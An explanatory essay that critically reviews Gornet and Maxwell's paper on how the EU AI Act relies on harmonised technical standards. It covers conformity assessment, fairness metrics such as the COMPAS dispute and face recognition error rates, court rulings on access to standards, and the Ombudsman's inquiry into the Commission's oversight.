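# Gornet and Maxwell on regulating AI through harmonised standards

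## The paper and the product safety rules it examines

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It places its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop and sell AI for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring or identifying people by their faces. To determine whether these systems comply, the EU chose a method it already uses for toys, lifts and medical devices. Manufacturers follow technical standards written by private organisations, then put the CE mark on their products to declare that they meet EU law.

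Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, both at the French engineering school Télécom Paris, examined that choice in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, published in Internet Policy Review in July 2024. The method was developed around physical safety, but the AI Act also has to protect fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. Gornet and Maxwell argue that no technical standard can certify that a system respects a right. They write that violations are "too context-specific and require a judicial determination".

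After the paper's introduction, part 2 covers the AI Act and its use of product safety tools. Part 3 covers the legal status of harmonised standards, the European standards that give the technical detail of a law's requirements, and includes a March 2024 Court of Justice ruling on public access to them. Part 4 contains the main argument, along with doubts about whether industry-led standards organisations have the legitimacy to deal with rights at all. Gornet and Maxwell think standards can supply a common vocabulary, ways of measuring and good internal procedures, but should not set how much unfairness is tolerable or how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

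Gornet took the subject further in her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), which Maxwell supervised. She analyses 436 AI ethics charters and interviews the experts who draft the AI Act standards. She concludes that the drafters keep the standards high-level to avoid hard normative choices, and proposes standards for specific uses instead.

Much of the 2024 argument relies on the premise that a harmonised standard will always tend towards setting a pass mark because following it has legal consequences. Whether that is right depends on how the product safety system works.

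### From legal requirement to CE mark

The EU's scheme for product law is called the New Legislative Framework. Laws under it set goals, called essential requirements, and leave the technical detail to standards. Manufacturers that meet these requirements can put the CE mark on their products and sell them in every member state, where differing national rules once held up trade.

A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants, for example, would have to meet the Act's essential requirements, because recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. It would have to run a risk management system, look for biases in its data that could lead to unlawful discrimination, keep logs, write technical documentation, inform its customers, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not specify a figure for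 accuracy or a test for bias.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the standards organisations for that detail in a standardisation request, which lists subjects and sets a deadline. They are free to refuse. For the AI Act, it sent a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations, and they accepted. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Experts from companies, universities and civil society groups take part in the committee through their national standards bodies, which charge membership fees. According to the Commission's FAQ on the standards, its officials attend the meetings but don't draft the text.

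Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission reviews it against the Act. If the standard reflects the law accurately, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The standard has legal effect only once it is cited there. An annex to the standard maps its clauses to the legal requirements they cover. Gornet and Maxwell question how thorough the review can be, given the Commission's limited staff and technical means, and they point out that neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard.

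Suppose the company now builds and tests its program according to a cited standard on data quality. Authorities must then presume that the program meets the data requirements that the standard covers. This presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to any authority that thinks the program breaks those requirements. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so if the standard leaves out human oversight, the company must show in some other way that it complies on that point.

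Nothing obliges the company to use the standard. It could devise its own method and justify it to the authorities. Gornet and Maxwell regard this freedom as mostly theoretical. They rely on an opinion by Advocate General Medina, an adviser to the Court of Justice, that going without the standard is a commercial risk no manufacturer would take. (They wrote before any AI Act standard existed, so this is a prediction from other kinds of product.)

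The remaining step is the conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets the law before it goes on sale. For some products, this must be done by a notified body, an outside organisation, usually private, that a member state has designated for the job. For others, the manufacturer does the check itself. The ranking program is one of these, so the company assesses it, signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark.

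No public authority has approved anything by this point. The Commission's guide to product rules describes the CE mark as a key indicator of compliance, but not proof of it. Gornet and Maxwell cite seriously defective breast implants and glucose monitors that carried the mark. They fear that people will take a CE mark on an AI system to mean that the system respects their rights.

### What the AI Act adds

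Before the AI Act, these tools served a fairly short list of aims. The EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation mentions health, safety and environmental protection, but not ethics or fundamental rights. A 2008 regulation on market surveillance adds consumer protection and security. A 2019 successor includes the catch-all "any other public interest", which Gornet and Maxwell think could cover fundamental rights, although legislators never said so explicitly.

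Gornet and Maxwell call the AI Act the first attempt to bring fundamental rights into a product safety scheme. This is slightly overstated, because the Commission could already require some connected devices to protect personal data and privacy under the Radio Equipment Directive of 2014, and both are rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. But the AI Act is far broader. It aims to protect fundamental rights as a whole, alongside health and safety, and the Commission can add a use to the high-risk list because of its effect on rights alone.

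One might expect the Commission to have ordered a standard on fundamental rights, then. It did not. Its request of May 2023 had ten subjects, and it kept the same scope when it replaced that request two years later with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025):

1. risk management systems
2. governance and quality of datasets
3. record keeping through logging
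4. transparency and information for users
5. human oversight
6. accuracy
7. robustness
8. cybersecurity
9. quality management systems for providers, including monitoring after sale
10. conformity assessment

In the general conditions that apply to all ten, the Commission asks for standards that help to eliminate or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It also asks, where applicable, for "objectively verifiable criteria" of compliance. Meeting both demands requires a criterion that any assessor could use to check whether a system puts someone's rights at risk. Gornet and Maxwell think nobody can write such a criterion. The preamble to the same decision still has the older formula, in which harmonised standards help to protect health, safety and the environment.

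Another worry is who would write such a criterion. Commenting on the 2023 request, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) warned that standards bodies may have neither the expertise nor the incentive to handle fundamental rights. JTC 21 has taken up some related subjects without being asked, including the trustworthiness of AI, AI-enhanced nudging and the skills of AI ethicists. Gornet and Maxwell take this as a sign that standards organisations are free to go beyond what the Commission requests. They are, but this freedom is less valuable than it sounds, because a standard brings a presumption of conformity only if the Commission requested it and then cites it.

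### The paper's legal statements and the Act in force

Gornet and Maxwell worked from the text of the AI Act that the European Parliament endorsed in March 2024. The Act entered into force that August. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July 2026 and, among other changes, postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment until December 2027. Some of the paper's statements about the law are less precise than the Act itself, and in places this affects the argument.

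Who carries out the conformity assessment is one such place. Gornet and Maxwell write that it depends on whether the system is in Annex III and whether the provider has applied harmonised standards. This could suggest that the recruitment company escapes an outside check by following the standards. In fact it faces no outside check either way. The European Commission's text of *Article 43*, together with the 2026 amendment, gives these rules:

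| Type of system | Who assesses it | What following the standards changes |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | The provider or a notified body | A provider that applies the standards in full may choose to assess itself; otherwise it needs a notified body |
| Other Annex III uses, including recruitment (points 2 to 8) | The provider | Nothing about who assesses |
| Products under the EU product laws in Annex I, Section A | Whoever the product law requires | Where that law lets manufacturers who follow standards assess themselves, they must also follow standards or common specifications for all the AI Act's requirements |

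Standards let makers of biometric systems avoid an outside assessment. Until there are standards, or a substitute from the Commission, these companies must go to a notified body. They also need one for any part of a standard that the Commission has cited with a restriction. The recruitment company gains less, because it can assess itself and affix the CE mark without a cited standard. Such a standard would still help it if an authority questioned its compliance, and perhaps with cautious customers. The paper's claim that standards are compulsory in practice therefore looks strongest for biometrics and some Annex I products. For most of Annex III, the claim rests only on the burden of proof.

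Gornet and Maxwell's concern about self-assessment, however, is better supported. Points 2 to 8 of Annex III cover schools, jobs, credit, policing, migration and the courts, where much of the danger to rights lies, and generally no one outside the provider has to examine these systems before sale. Article 43 allows the Commission to require assessment by notified bodies in these areas after considering how well self-assessment protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and whether enough notified bodies have the capacity. The 2026 amendment kept that power and the rules for Annex III. For Annex I products, it made explicit that a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body.

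Gornet and Maxwell doubt that notified bodies know enough about fundamental rights, so having more of them would not resolve their concern. They cite ISO/IEC 17011 as evidence of what accreditation covers, although, going by its title, it sets requirements for the organisations that accredit assessors. Their doubt does not depend on this citation. They also describe the whole chain, from drafting to auditing, as private, with the EU institutions only approving and supervising. There is at least one exception, because a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place when a biometric system is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU bodies.

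A larger correction concerns fundamental rights impact assessments, in which an organisation works out, before it starts using a system, whose rights the system may affect and what to do about it. Gornet and Maxwell write that this assessment will be mandatory for the high-risk systems in Annex III, but only some deployers (the organisations that use a system) have to do one. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 27*, the duty applies to public bodies and to private entities that provide public services, for every Annex III use except critical infrastructure. It also applies to anyone who uses AI to score people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

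So a supermarket chain that buys the ranking program to hire cashiers does not have to carry out such an assessment, but a city council that buys the same program does. A private hospital probably does too, because the European Commission's text of Recital 96 includes healthcare among its examples of public services.

Deployers covered by the rule must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it may affect, and the specific risks to those groups. They must also describe how humans will oversee the system and what they will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. They then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Since July 2026 they can reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment.

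If violations of rights depend on context, an assessment by the organisation that knows the context is the obvious complement to a standard. The Act requires this assessment of far fewer organisations than Gornet and Maxwell suggest. For the supermarket's applicants, the Act mostly offers the provider's own assessment, plus whatever the supermarket does under its other duties.

The paper also overstates the Commission's fallback power. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself, and they bring the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. Gornet and Maxwell write that the Commission has the task of drafting them where harmonised standards do not exist, are insufficient, or deal poorly with fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 41*, the Commission "may" adopt them, and only if two conditions are both met. First, the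 Commission must have requested a standard, and the standards organisations must have refused, missed the deadline, or produced one that departs from the request or does too little about fundamental rights. Second, the Commission must not have cited any standard covering the relevant requirements, nor expect to within a reasonable period.

The second condition greatly limits the fundamental rights ground. If the Commission receives a weak draft standard on data quality, it can decline to cite the draft and, if nothing better is on the way, write its own rules. Once it has cited a standard that covers the data requirements, it can no longer use Article 41 to replace that standard with common specifications, even if the standard later proves inadequate for protecting people's rights.

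## Fairness measures: can a standard certify respect for a right?

Gornet and Maxwell's main example of a right that resists certification is non-discrimination. Engineers usually approach it by measuring fairness. They compare how often a system selects people from different groups, or how often it gets them wrong, and a standard could turn any of these comparisons into a pass mark. Gornet and Maxwell argue that it should not. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

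1. Fairness has many technical measures.
2. Some of them conflict, so a system can do well on one and badly on another.
3. Choosing a measure, or the score that counts as a pass, is a judgement about people's rights, even when it looks technical.
4. Such judgements depend on context, and they belong to legislators, regulators and courts.

They conclude that standards should leave these choices alone, and that meeting a standard cannot prove that a system respects the right.

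### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and some US courts see its scores when they decide on bail. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica correctly reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk score meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

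In a hypothetical example, a tool scores two groups of 1,000 defendants each. Half of group A and 30% of group B will reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people the tool flags will reoffend, and it flags 60% of the people who will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 500 | 300 |
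| Non-reoffenders the tool flags | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

The tool is fair by Northpointe's test but badly unfair by ProPublica's, because a harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as a risk.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general result:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

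Here $p$ is the share of the group that reoffends, $PPV$ the share of flagged people who reoffend, $FNR$ the share of reoffenders the tool misses, and $FPR$ the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags. If $p$ differs between two groups while $PPV$ and $FNR$ are the same, $FPR$ must also differ, unless every flag is correct. Better engineering can't equalise $FPR$ under those conditions. One way to lower group A's $FPR$ to 17% would be to flag only 26% of the group's reoffenders. Another would be to make the tool more accurate for group A alone, so that 78% of the group's flags were correct, but a flag would then indicate a different probability of reoffending in each group.

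In the real data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, some imbalance was inevitable once COMPAS passed Northpointe's test. Statistics alone cannot determine which imbalance is worse, because fairness, as Chouldechova writes, is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that equal selection rates and equal error rates, which usually conflict, can coexist under very specific conditions when a system sorts people into more than two classes. They still call the selection of a criterion an unavoidable normative choice.

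Gornet and Maxwell also discuss which groups to compare, a choice that is easier to overlook. Suppose a program for ranking job applicants shortlists 20% of Black women, 40% of Black men, 40% of white women and 20% of white men, from groups of equal size. The overall shortlisting rate is then 30% for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants alike, so an assessor who checked sex and race separately would find no disparity.

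### Face recognition errors

Face recognition software can fail in two ways. One is a false match, in which it takes two different people for the same person. In a police search, this can get an innocent person arrested. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, mention three such arrests reported in the US in the summer of 2020, all of African American men. When the software controls a door lock, a false match lets a stranger in and puts the people inside at risk.

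A false non-match is a failure to recognise that two pictures show the same person. It can lock an employee out, delay a traveller at the border, or let a suspect go unnoticed in a police search. Developers can reduce false matches by requiring a closer resemblance, but this increases false non-matches.

Even for one type of error, there are several ways to summarise the differences between groups. Here are three invented algorithms, with false matches per 10,000 comparisons in four groups:

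| Rates in the four groups | Average | Worst divided by best | Worst divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.5, 5, 5, 5 | 3.9 | 10 | 1.3 |

The plain average is the same for the top two rows, although one group in the second row gets nine times as many false matches as the others. The worst-to-best ratio shows this difference, but it is too sensitive to the lowest rate. If the rate for one of the better-off groups in that row fell from 1 to 0.5, the ratio would jump from 9 to 18, even though nothing had changed for the worst-off group.

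Gornet and Maxwell make both points using a 2022 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their criticism of averages needs a qualification, because NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which publishes current test results, includes measures that divide the worst group's rate by an average, and these do pick out the second row. The disagreement returns in the third row, which looks slightly worse than the second by one ratio and much better by the other.

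A fairness score can also depend on how the two types of error are weighed against each other. Howard and colleagues examined two proposed scores on data from 126 algorithms. Both scores combine false matches and false non-matches, with a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much each counts. The mathematics does not determine that weight. A police force and a company that wants staff to get through its doors quickly might reasonably choose very different weights, and NIST calls the relative importance of the two errors "highly application dependent".

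### What a court would ask

Suppose the ranking program rejects an applicant, who then goes to court. EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, a practice that looks neutral but would put people who share a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, at a particular disadvantage. The practice is still lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

A fairness score cannot settle either half of that test. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on monitoring hiring algorithms, says that a court may find a system discriminatory even if it did well on a fairness measure, and that a disadvantage that shows up in the measure may be justified. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, likewise describes fundamental rights as unquantifiable and applied case by case.

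This is good support for the claim that courts make the final decision, but an assessment made before a case reaches court can still be useful. As Grazioso and colleagues point out, the legal definition covers disadvantage that a practice *would* cause, so an auditor can look for it before anyone suffers harm. A statistical gap can also be enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer. So a fairness measure can be serious evidence in a discrimination case, though it can't decide the case.

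Gornet and Maxwell also pay too little attention to what the presumption of conformity covers. The presumption concerns the requirements of the AI Act, and Meding shows that those on bias are mostly about data. The Act's explicit rule on biased outputs applies only to systems that keep learning after sale, where one biased output may influence later ones. For other outputs, ordinary non-discrimination law can still apply. So an employer could not defeat the applicant's claim simply by pointing to a harmonised standard on data.

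Legally, then, the CE mark does not certify that a system respects the right to non-discrimination. Gauci (2025), in *The European Union's AI Settlement*, reports a broader version of this argument from the scholars Yiyang Mei and Matthew Sag, who say the EU uses the language of rights to describe what is really risk management. The remaining danger is that people will believe the mark covers more than it does.

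### Flattering numbers and the CE mark

Gornet and Maxwell expect manufacturers to publish the measure by which their system is fair and leave out the others. They think a standard would make this worse, because any measure it included would gain legitimacy. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares the practice to p-hacking, in which researchers run many statistical tests and report only the significant results. Besides choosing a favourable measure, a company can add or drop the characteristics it analyses until the result looks good.

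People can also read the same data in opposite ways without hiding any of it. In 2019 NIST published a large study of demographic effects, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. The Security Industry Association stresses in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that nearly all comparisons between countries gave false match rates below 1%. The civil liberties site Privacy SOS calls the gaps between groups "significant, not minor".

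The trade association's preferred number is less reassuring than it seems. In one of its examples, an algorithm has a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men. If the police used it to compare a Black woman's picture with those of 10,000 other Black women, one by one, they would get about ten false matches.

According to research that Gornet and Maxwell cite, consumers often mistake the CE mark for a guarantee of quality and struggle to explain what it represents. The defective breast implants and glucose monitors are more relevant to CE marking in general than to rights, since both products failed at the kind of thing the mark was designed for. But a laboratory can cut open an implant or check a monitor against a blood test, while an applicant whom the ranking program puts 40th out of 200 can't do anything comparable and usually doesn't know how it treated the other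 199.

### What standards may and may not contain

Gornet and Maxwell still see a role for standards in fairness. A standard could list the measures known from research and specify how to calculate each one, so that two companies reporting a false match rate mean the same thing. It could explain how to manage risks, carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment or structure a conformity assessment. It could set out what an ethics officer needs to know and which decisions that person may make. It could also require companies to disclose their results in a common format, which would let buyers compare products and give regulators and judges information they could use.

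Gornet and Maxwell rule out standards that set tolerable levels of unfairness or trade-offs with accuracy. They also rule out standards that state which risks are acceptable, which definition of fairness fits a particular use, or which groups to evaluate in that use. For the ranking program, a standard could require the company to report shortlisting rates and error rates for men and women, but it could not declare a gap of five percentage points acceptable.

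Gornet and Maxwell take their emphasis on disclosure from Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024). *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* describes three options for standards organisations. The organisations could answer the hard normative questions themselves, though they have little democratic legitimacy to do so. They could write down whatever consensus they find, which would leave developers or users to define what fairness requires. Or their standards could prescribe a minimum of testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people with the legitimacy to decide can do so locally. Laux and colleagues prefer this third option, which they call "ethical disclosure by default".

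The two proposals are similar, but Laux and colleagues pay more attention to the provider's power. They explicitly intend their minimum requirements to limit the provider's discretion, whereas Gornet and Maxwell mostly describe what a standard may helpfully include.

Public reporting would be the hardest part to achieve. The AI Act already requires providers to record how they measured potentially discriminatory impacts, but in technical documentation meant for authorities and assessors. Meding doubts that standards can always go beyond what the Act requires, so a duty to publish might need new legislation.

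### Is safety different?

Standards for physical products often set thresholds, such as how long a door must resist fire. Those thresholds involve value judgements too. Somebody chose 30 minutes because 60 would cost too much, knowing that a few people would need the extra time. If standards bodies may make such judgements about lives, it isn't obvious why they may not make similar ones about fairness.

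One of Gornet and Maxwell's two reasons is that AI systems are probabilistic and react differently depending on the situation and their training data, which makes thresholds nearly impossible to set today. But this applies equally to an AI system that detects pedestrians and one that ranks applicants, so it is a difference between AI and older products rather than between rights and safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) compared AI with more established sectors and also found that precise standards are difficult to set for AI in general, and that discrimination and other nonphysical harms add to the difficulty.

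Gornet and Maxwell also object that a fairness threshold would set an acceptable level of discrimination, which the law does not allow. But a gap between groups is not necessarily discrimination. EU law tolerates gaps that are justified, and a limit on gaps would not by itself permit anyone to discriminate. The difference between safety and rights in the value judgements they require seems to be one of degree.

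But the possibility of justification does create a difference in kind. Suppose a fire brigade and a call centre use the same program, which favours physically strong applicants and so shortlists fewer women. The gap is the same in both, but the fire brigade may well be able to justify it and the call centre almost certainly can't. No number in a standard can capture that difference, because it depends on the employer's reasons, whereas a fire door burns equally fast in both buildings.

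So a threshold alone can't show that a system respects the right to non-discrimination, but it could still be useful as a trigger. A standard might require the provider to investigate any gap above a certain size, look for a less harmful alternative and write down its reasons. This would fit Pavlidis's argument that fundamental rights already work in the AI Act as "legal thresholds and procedural triggers". Gornet and Maxwell don't consider this possibility, though one of their warnings would apply to it. Companies might aim just below the trigger, call the result "fair enough" and stop there.

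### Who sets the level instead

If the standard sets no acceptable level of unfairness, someone else has to, because the company cannot sell the ranking program without accepting some level. Gornet and Maxwell want the regulator and the judge to decide. But regulators and judges will usually see the program only after it has been ranking people for a while, if they see it at all. A claimant must first present facts that suggest discrimination, and *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that indirect discrimination can stay hidden. Until a regulator or judge examines the program, the provider chooses the level, and for most high-risk uses it also assesses its own product.

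This is a weakness in the proposal. Gornet and Maxwell accept that the provider remains responsible for evaluating risks, but elsewhere they question whether a provider has the legitimacy to assess risks to rights without outside control. Their proposal therefore keeps the judgement away from a standards committee with doubtful legitimacy and gives it, at least at first, to a company with less legitimacy. Compulsory disclosure would help by giving claimants evidence, but the company would still make the initial choice.

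*Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025) suggests that fundamental rights impact assessments could be used to select fairness measures and set acceptable thresholds for each context. This would bring the decision closer to the people affected, but the organisation using the system would be judging its own conduct, and many private employers don't have to do such an assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, doesn't expect the Act or its standards to resolve the political questions and has proposed a benchmarking institute to address them.

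The closest thing to a published reply, Davis and Schmidt's opinion piece *Standardised bias* (2025) in the same journal, is more sympathetic to standards. Davis and Schmidt agree that bias is contested and depends on context, and they warn that standards may be too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems. But they defend the decision to rely on standards because standards bodies have expertise, can move faster than legislators and give companies legal certainty. They write that the choice is easy to criticise, but that an alternative is harder to find within the system the EU has chosen.

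Gornet has since moved some way towards more demanding requirements by proposing use-specific standards in her thesis. A standard written only for recruitment tools could deal with much of what makes a general fairness threshold unworkable, but it would not give the committee any more authority to decide how much disadvantage women or older applicants should put up with. The Commission has a better claim to that authority and could use it in common specifications, within the limits of Article 41.

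## Access to standards: the Public.Resource.Org ruling and the Ombudsman's inquiry

Standards organisations keep the copyright in their standards and charge for them, so a rejected job applicant would normally have to buy the standard behind the program that ranked them in order to read it. The public also can't read the minutes of the meetings where experts draft the standards. Gornet and Maxwell think these limits on access fit badly with the legal weight of harmonised standards, which they trace through three rulings of the Court of Justice.

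### What the Court decided

Fra.bo, decided in July 2012, concerned an Italian manufacturer of copper pipe fittings that had lost its certificate from a private German association. German law presumed that certified products were compliant, so selling without the certificate was very difficult. The Court held that the EU's rules on the free movement of goods applied to the association even though it was private. Gornet and Maxwell cite the case to show that harmonised standards can be compulsory in practice. The standard in Fra.bo was the association's own, so the case supports them only by analogy. The analogy is still close, because a legal presumption had made a voluntary document hard to avoid.

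In James Elliott, decided on 27 October 2016, the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to read a harmonised European standard for crushed stone. An Irish builder had bought the stone for a youth centre in Dublin, where the floors and ceilings later cracked. The Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. It also held that the presumption in favour of products that follow the standard did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the stone was fit for sale.

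That last point raises a problem for Gornet and Maxwell's conclusion from the case law that harmonised standards are "the equivalent of a legally binding regulation". The Court can interpret a harmonised standard because the standard is part of EU law, but that status doesn't oblige a company to follow it, or a judge in a contract dispute to accept a product because it complies.

The third case began when two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel. The Commission refused in January 2019. It relied on Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on access to documents, under which an institution must withhold a document if disclosure would harm commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The General Court, the EU's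 lower court, sided with the Commission on 14 July 2021. (Gornet and Maxwell put the refusal in 2021 and the ruling ten days too late.)

On appeal, Advocate General Medina went further than the Court later did. In her opinion of 22 June 2023, she treated the Commission as the institution that adopts harmonised standards and the standards organisations as bodies that only prepare them. She also called the standards indispensable for enforcing EU legislation. Several of the paper's strongest statements come from this opinion, which did not bind the Court.

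On 5 March 2024, the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards, because they form part of EU law and people may need them to check whether a product complies. It described the Commission's role in standardisation as central, but did not call the Commission the author of the standards. The non-profits had also argued that harmonised standards cannot be copyrighted at all, since nobody can own the law, but the Court did not rule on this because it did not need to.

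The applicant could ask the Commission for a cited standard and read it, but the judgment doesn't settle whether she could post it online. Gornet and Maxwell also thought it unclear whether the Commission now had to publish harmonised standards or only supply them on request. The Commission has since accepted "an obligation to disclose standards that form part of EU law". This goes beyond the four toy and nickel standards but leaves open whether the Commission must publish standards without being asked.

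### Who is responsible for the content

If standards are part of the law, it matters who writes them. Gornet and Maxwell object that industry mostly leads the standards organisations, so companies help draft the rules for their own products, and voters cannot remove those companies. Like the ICCL, they also doubt that the organisations' members know enough about fundamental rights.

International standards add to the problem. Gornet and Maxwell report that almost 33% of CEN's publications come from ISO and 73% of CENELEC's from IEC, two global standards organisations in which European consumer groups and trade unions have no official right to take part. An existing ISO or IEC standard takes precedence as a harmonised standard unless it can't meet the Commission's request. However, the Commission has rejected at least one such standard for the AI Act. It found ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI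 management systems, unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management, partly because its concept of risk differs from the Act's.

Gornet and Maxwell see the European Commission's control over the process as a partial remedy, because one could regard the Commission as the politically responsible author of the standards. But in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), written for a civil society group that was preparing a report on AI standards, the Commission denied responsibility for the content that the standards organisations produce and for how they produce it.

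In July 2025, the group complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. She opened an inquiry that September with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, in which she found the denial "difficult to reconcile with recent case law". In James Elliott, the Court had relied on the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards organisations.

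The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that the quotation was incomplete, because the Commission had also mentioned its power to review and reject standards. It accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and check the final drafts. But it still regards the technical content as the standards organisations' responsibility, and considers that it has no power to interfere with that content if a standard follows the right procedure and meets the law's requirements.

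This division is hard to maintain for the AI Act. Officials checking a standard on toys can often look up what the law requires, but to check whether a clause on bias matches the AI Act, they have to decide how much it demands, which is a question of substance.

The Commission's reply now provides some evidence against Gornet and Maxwell's doubts about how thorough its review can be. The Commission said seven officials were registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21, and it planned to review the AI standards itself, with help from its Joint Research Centre and without relying on outside consultants. About a dozen officials had already commented on all the drafts in a trial run. That is a real effort, but a dozen people is not many for ten subjects, and the Commission was judging its own capacity.

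The checklist for the review raises another difficulty, which Gornet and Maxwell did not foresee. Like the standardisation request, it wants compliance to be objectively verifiable, in this case through reproducible tests. It also asks for requirements on the design and properties of the product, not on the company's competence or resources. Much of what Gornet and Maxwell want standards to contain, such as the skills an ethics officer needs, concerns the company. Applied literally, the checklist would push drafters away from that material and towards the measurable product criteria that the two authors distrust. (It can't apply literally everywhere, since the Act itself requires providers to have a quality management system.)

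### Can Parliament or the member states stop a standard?

Gornet and Maxwell point out that Parliament and the member states have no veto, but the paper omits the closest thing to one, the formal objection. Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's regulation on standardisation, Parliament or any member state can formally object that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover. If the Commission has already cited the standard, it must decide whether to maintain, restrict or withdraw the citation. If the objection comes before citation, the Commission decides whether to cite the standard.

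If Parliament thinks a cited standard on data quality is too lenient towards recruitment tools, it can object and make the Commission reconsider the standard, but the Commission doesn't have to agree. Parliament must also show that the standard doesn't meet the Act's requirements, so an objection isn't suited to a complaint that the requirements themselves are too weak. Providers can keep relying on the standard while it remains cited.

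Still, an objection would matter more for the AI Act than for most product laws. Withdrawing the citation might restore the Commission's power to write common specifications, although Article 41 could be read to mean that a standard it once cited still prevents this.

### The complaint about secrecy

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts who develop harmonised standards, and to make consultants name the clients they represent. It also asked for public minutes and working documents, and for a better balance of interests. It modelled these requests on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise on policy.

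The Observatory had already made an ordinary request for documents in May 2025. The Commission answered that August that it did not receive the committee's agendas and minutes directly, and did not hold documents showing who the experts worked for. The first claim is less convincing than the second, because by the Commission's own account five officials in its AI Office and a few of their colleagues have logins for the platform where JTC 21 keeps its folders. They can apparently read documents that the Commission treats as not in its possession when it answers access requests. The platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, not who employs them. The Observatory did not ask for a review of the answer, though it had the right to.

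The Commission's main argument against disclosure starts from Public.Resource.Org. A harmonised standard is part of EU law because it has legal effects, which it gains only when the Commission cites it. Drafts, agendas, minutes and experts' contributions are therefore not law, and the ruling creates no overriding public interest in disclosing them. Without such an interest, the Commission argues, it must refuse disclosure because it would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

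Most of this is sound, but the conclusion goes too far. The argument shows that Public.Resource.Org doesn't require the Commission to release drafts and minutes, but it doesn't rule out other legal grounds. The access law covers an institution's documents in general, and the public interest in seeing a document can be overriding even if the document isn't law. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, Anjinho pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

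The applicant can read a standard once the Commission has cited it, but by then the committee has made the choices she might object to. Her one earlier opportunity is the public enquiry that CEN and CENELEC hold before the final vote, when anyone can comment on the draft through a national standards body. That draft is already fairly finished, and it does not show who argued for a clause or what the committee rejected.

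The Commission's better objection to copying the rules for expert groups was that members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which companies that make AI systems could not honestly do. JTC 21 would then lose much of its technical knowledge. But this objection applies only to the declaration rule. Publishing an expert's employer excludes nobody, and the Commission wrote only that the effect of doing so on CEN and CENELEC's business model would need assessment.

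Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and announced the result two days later. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable, meaningfully reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve more of civil society. But she encouraged it to use the means it had to make the organisations more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her office emphasised the call for transparency in its headline, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

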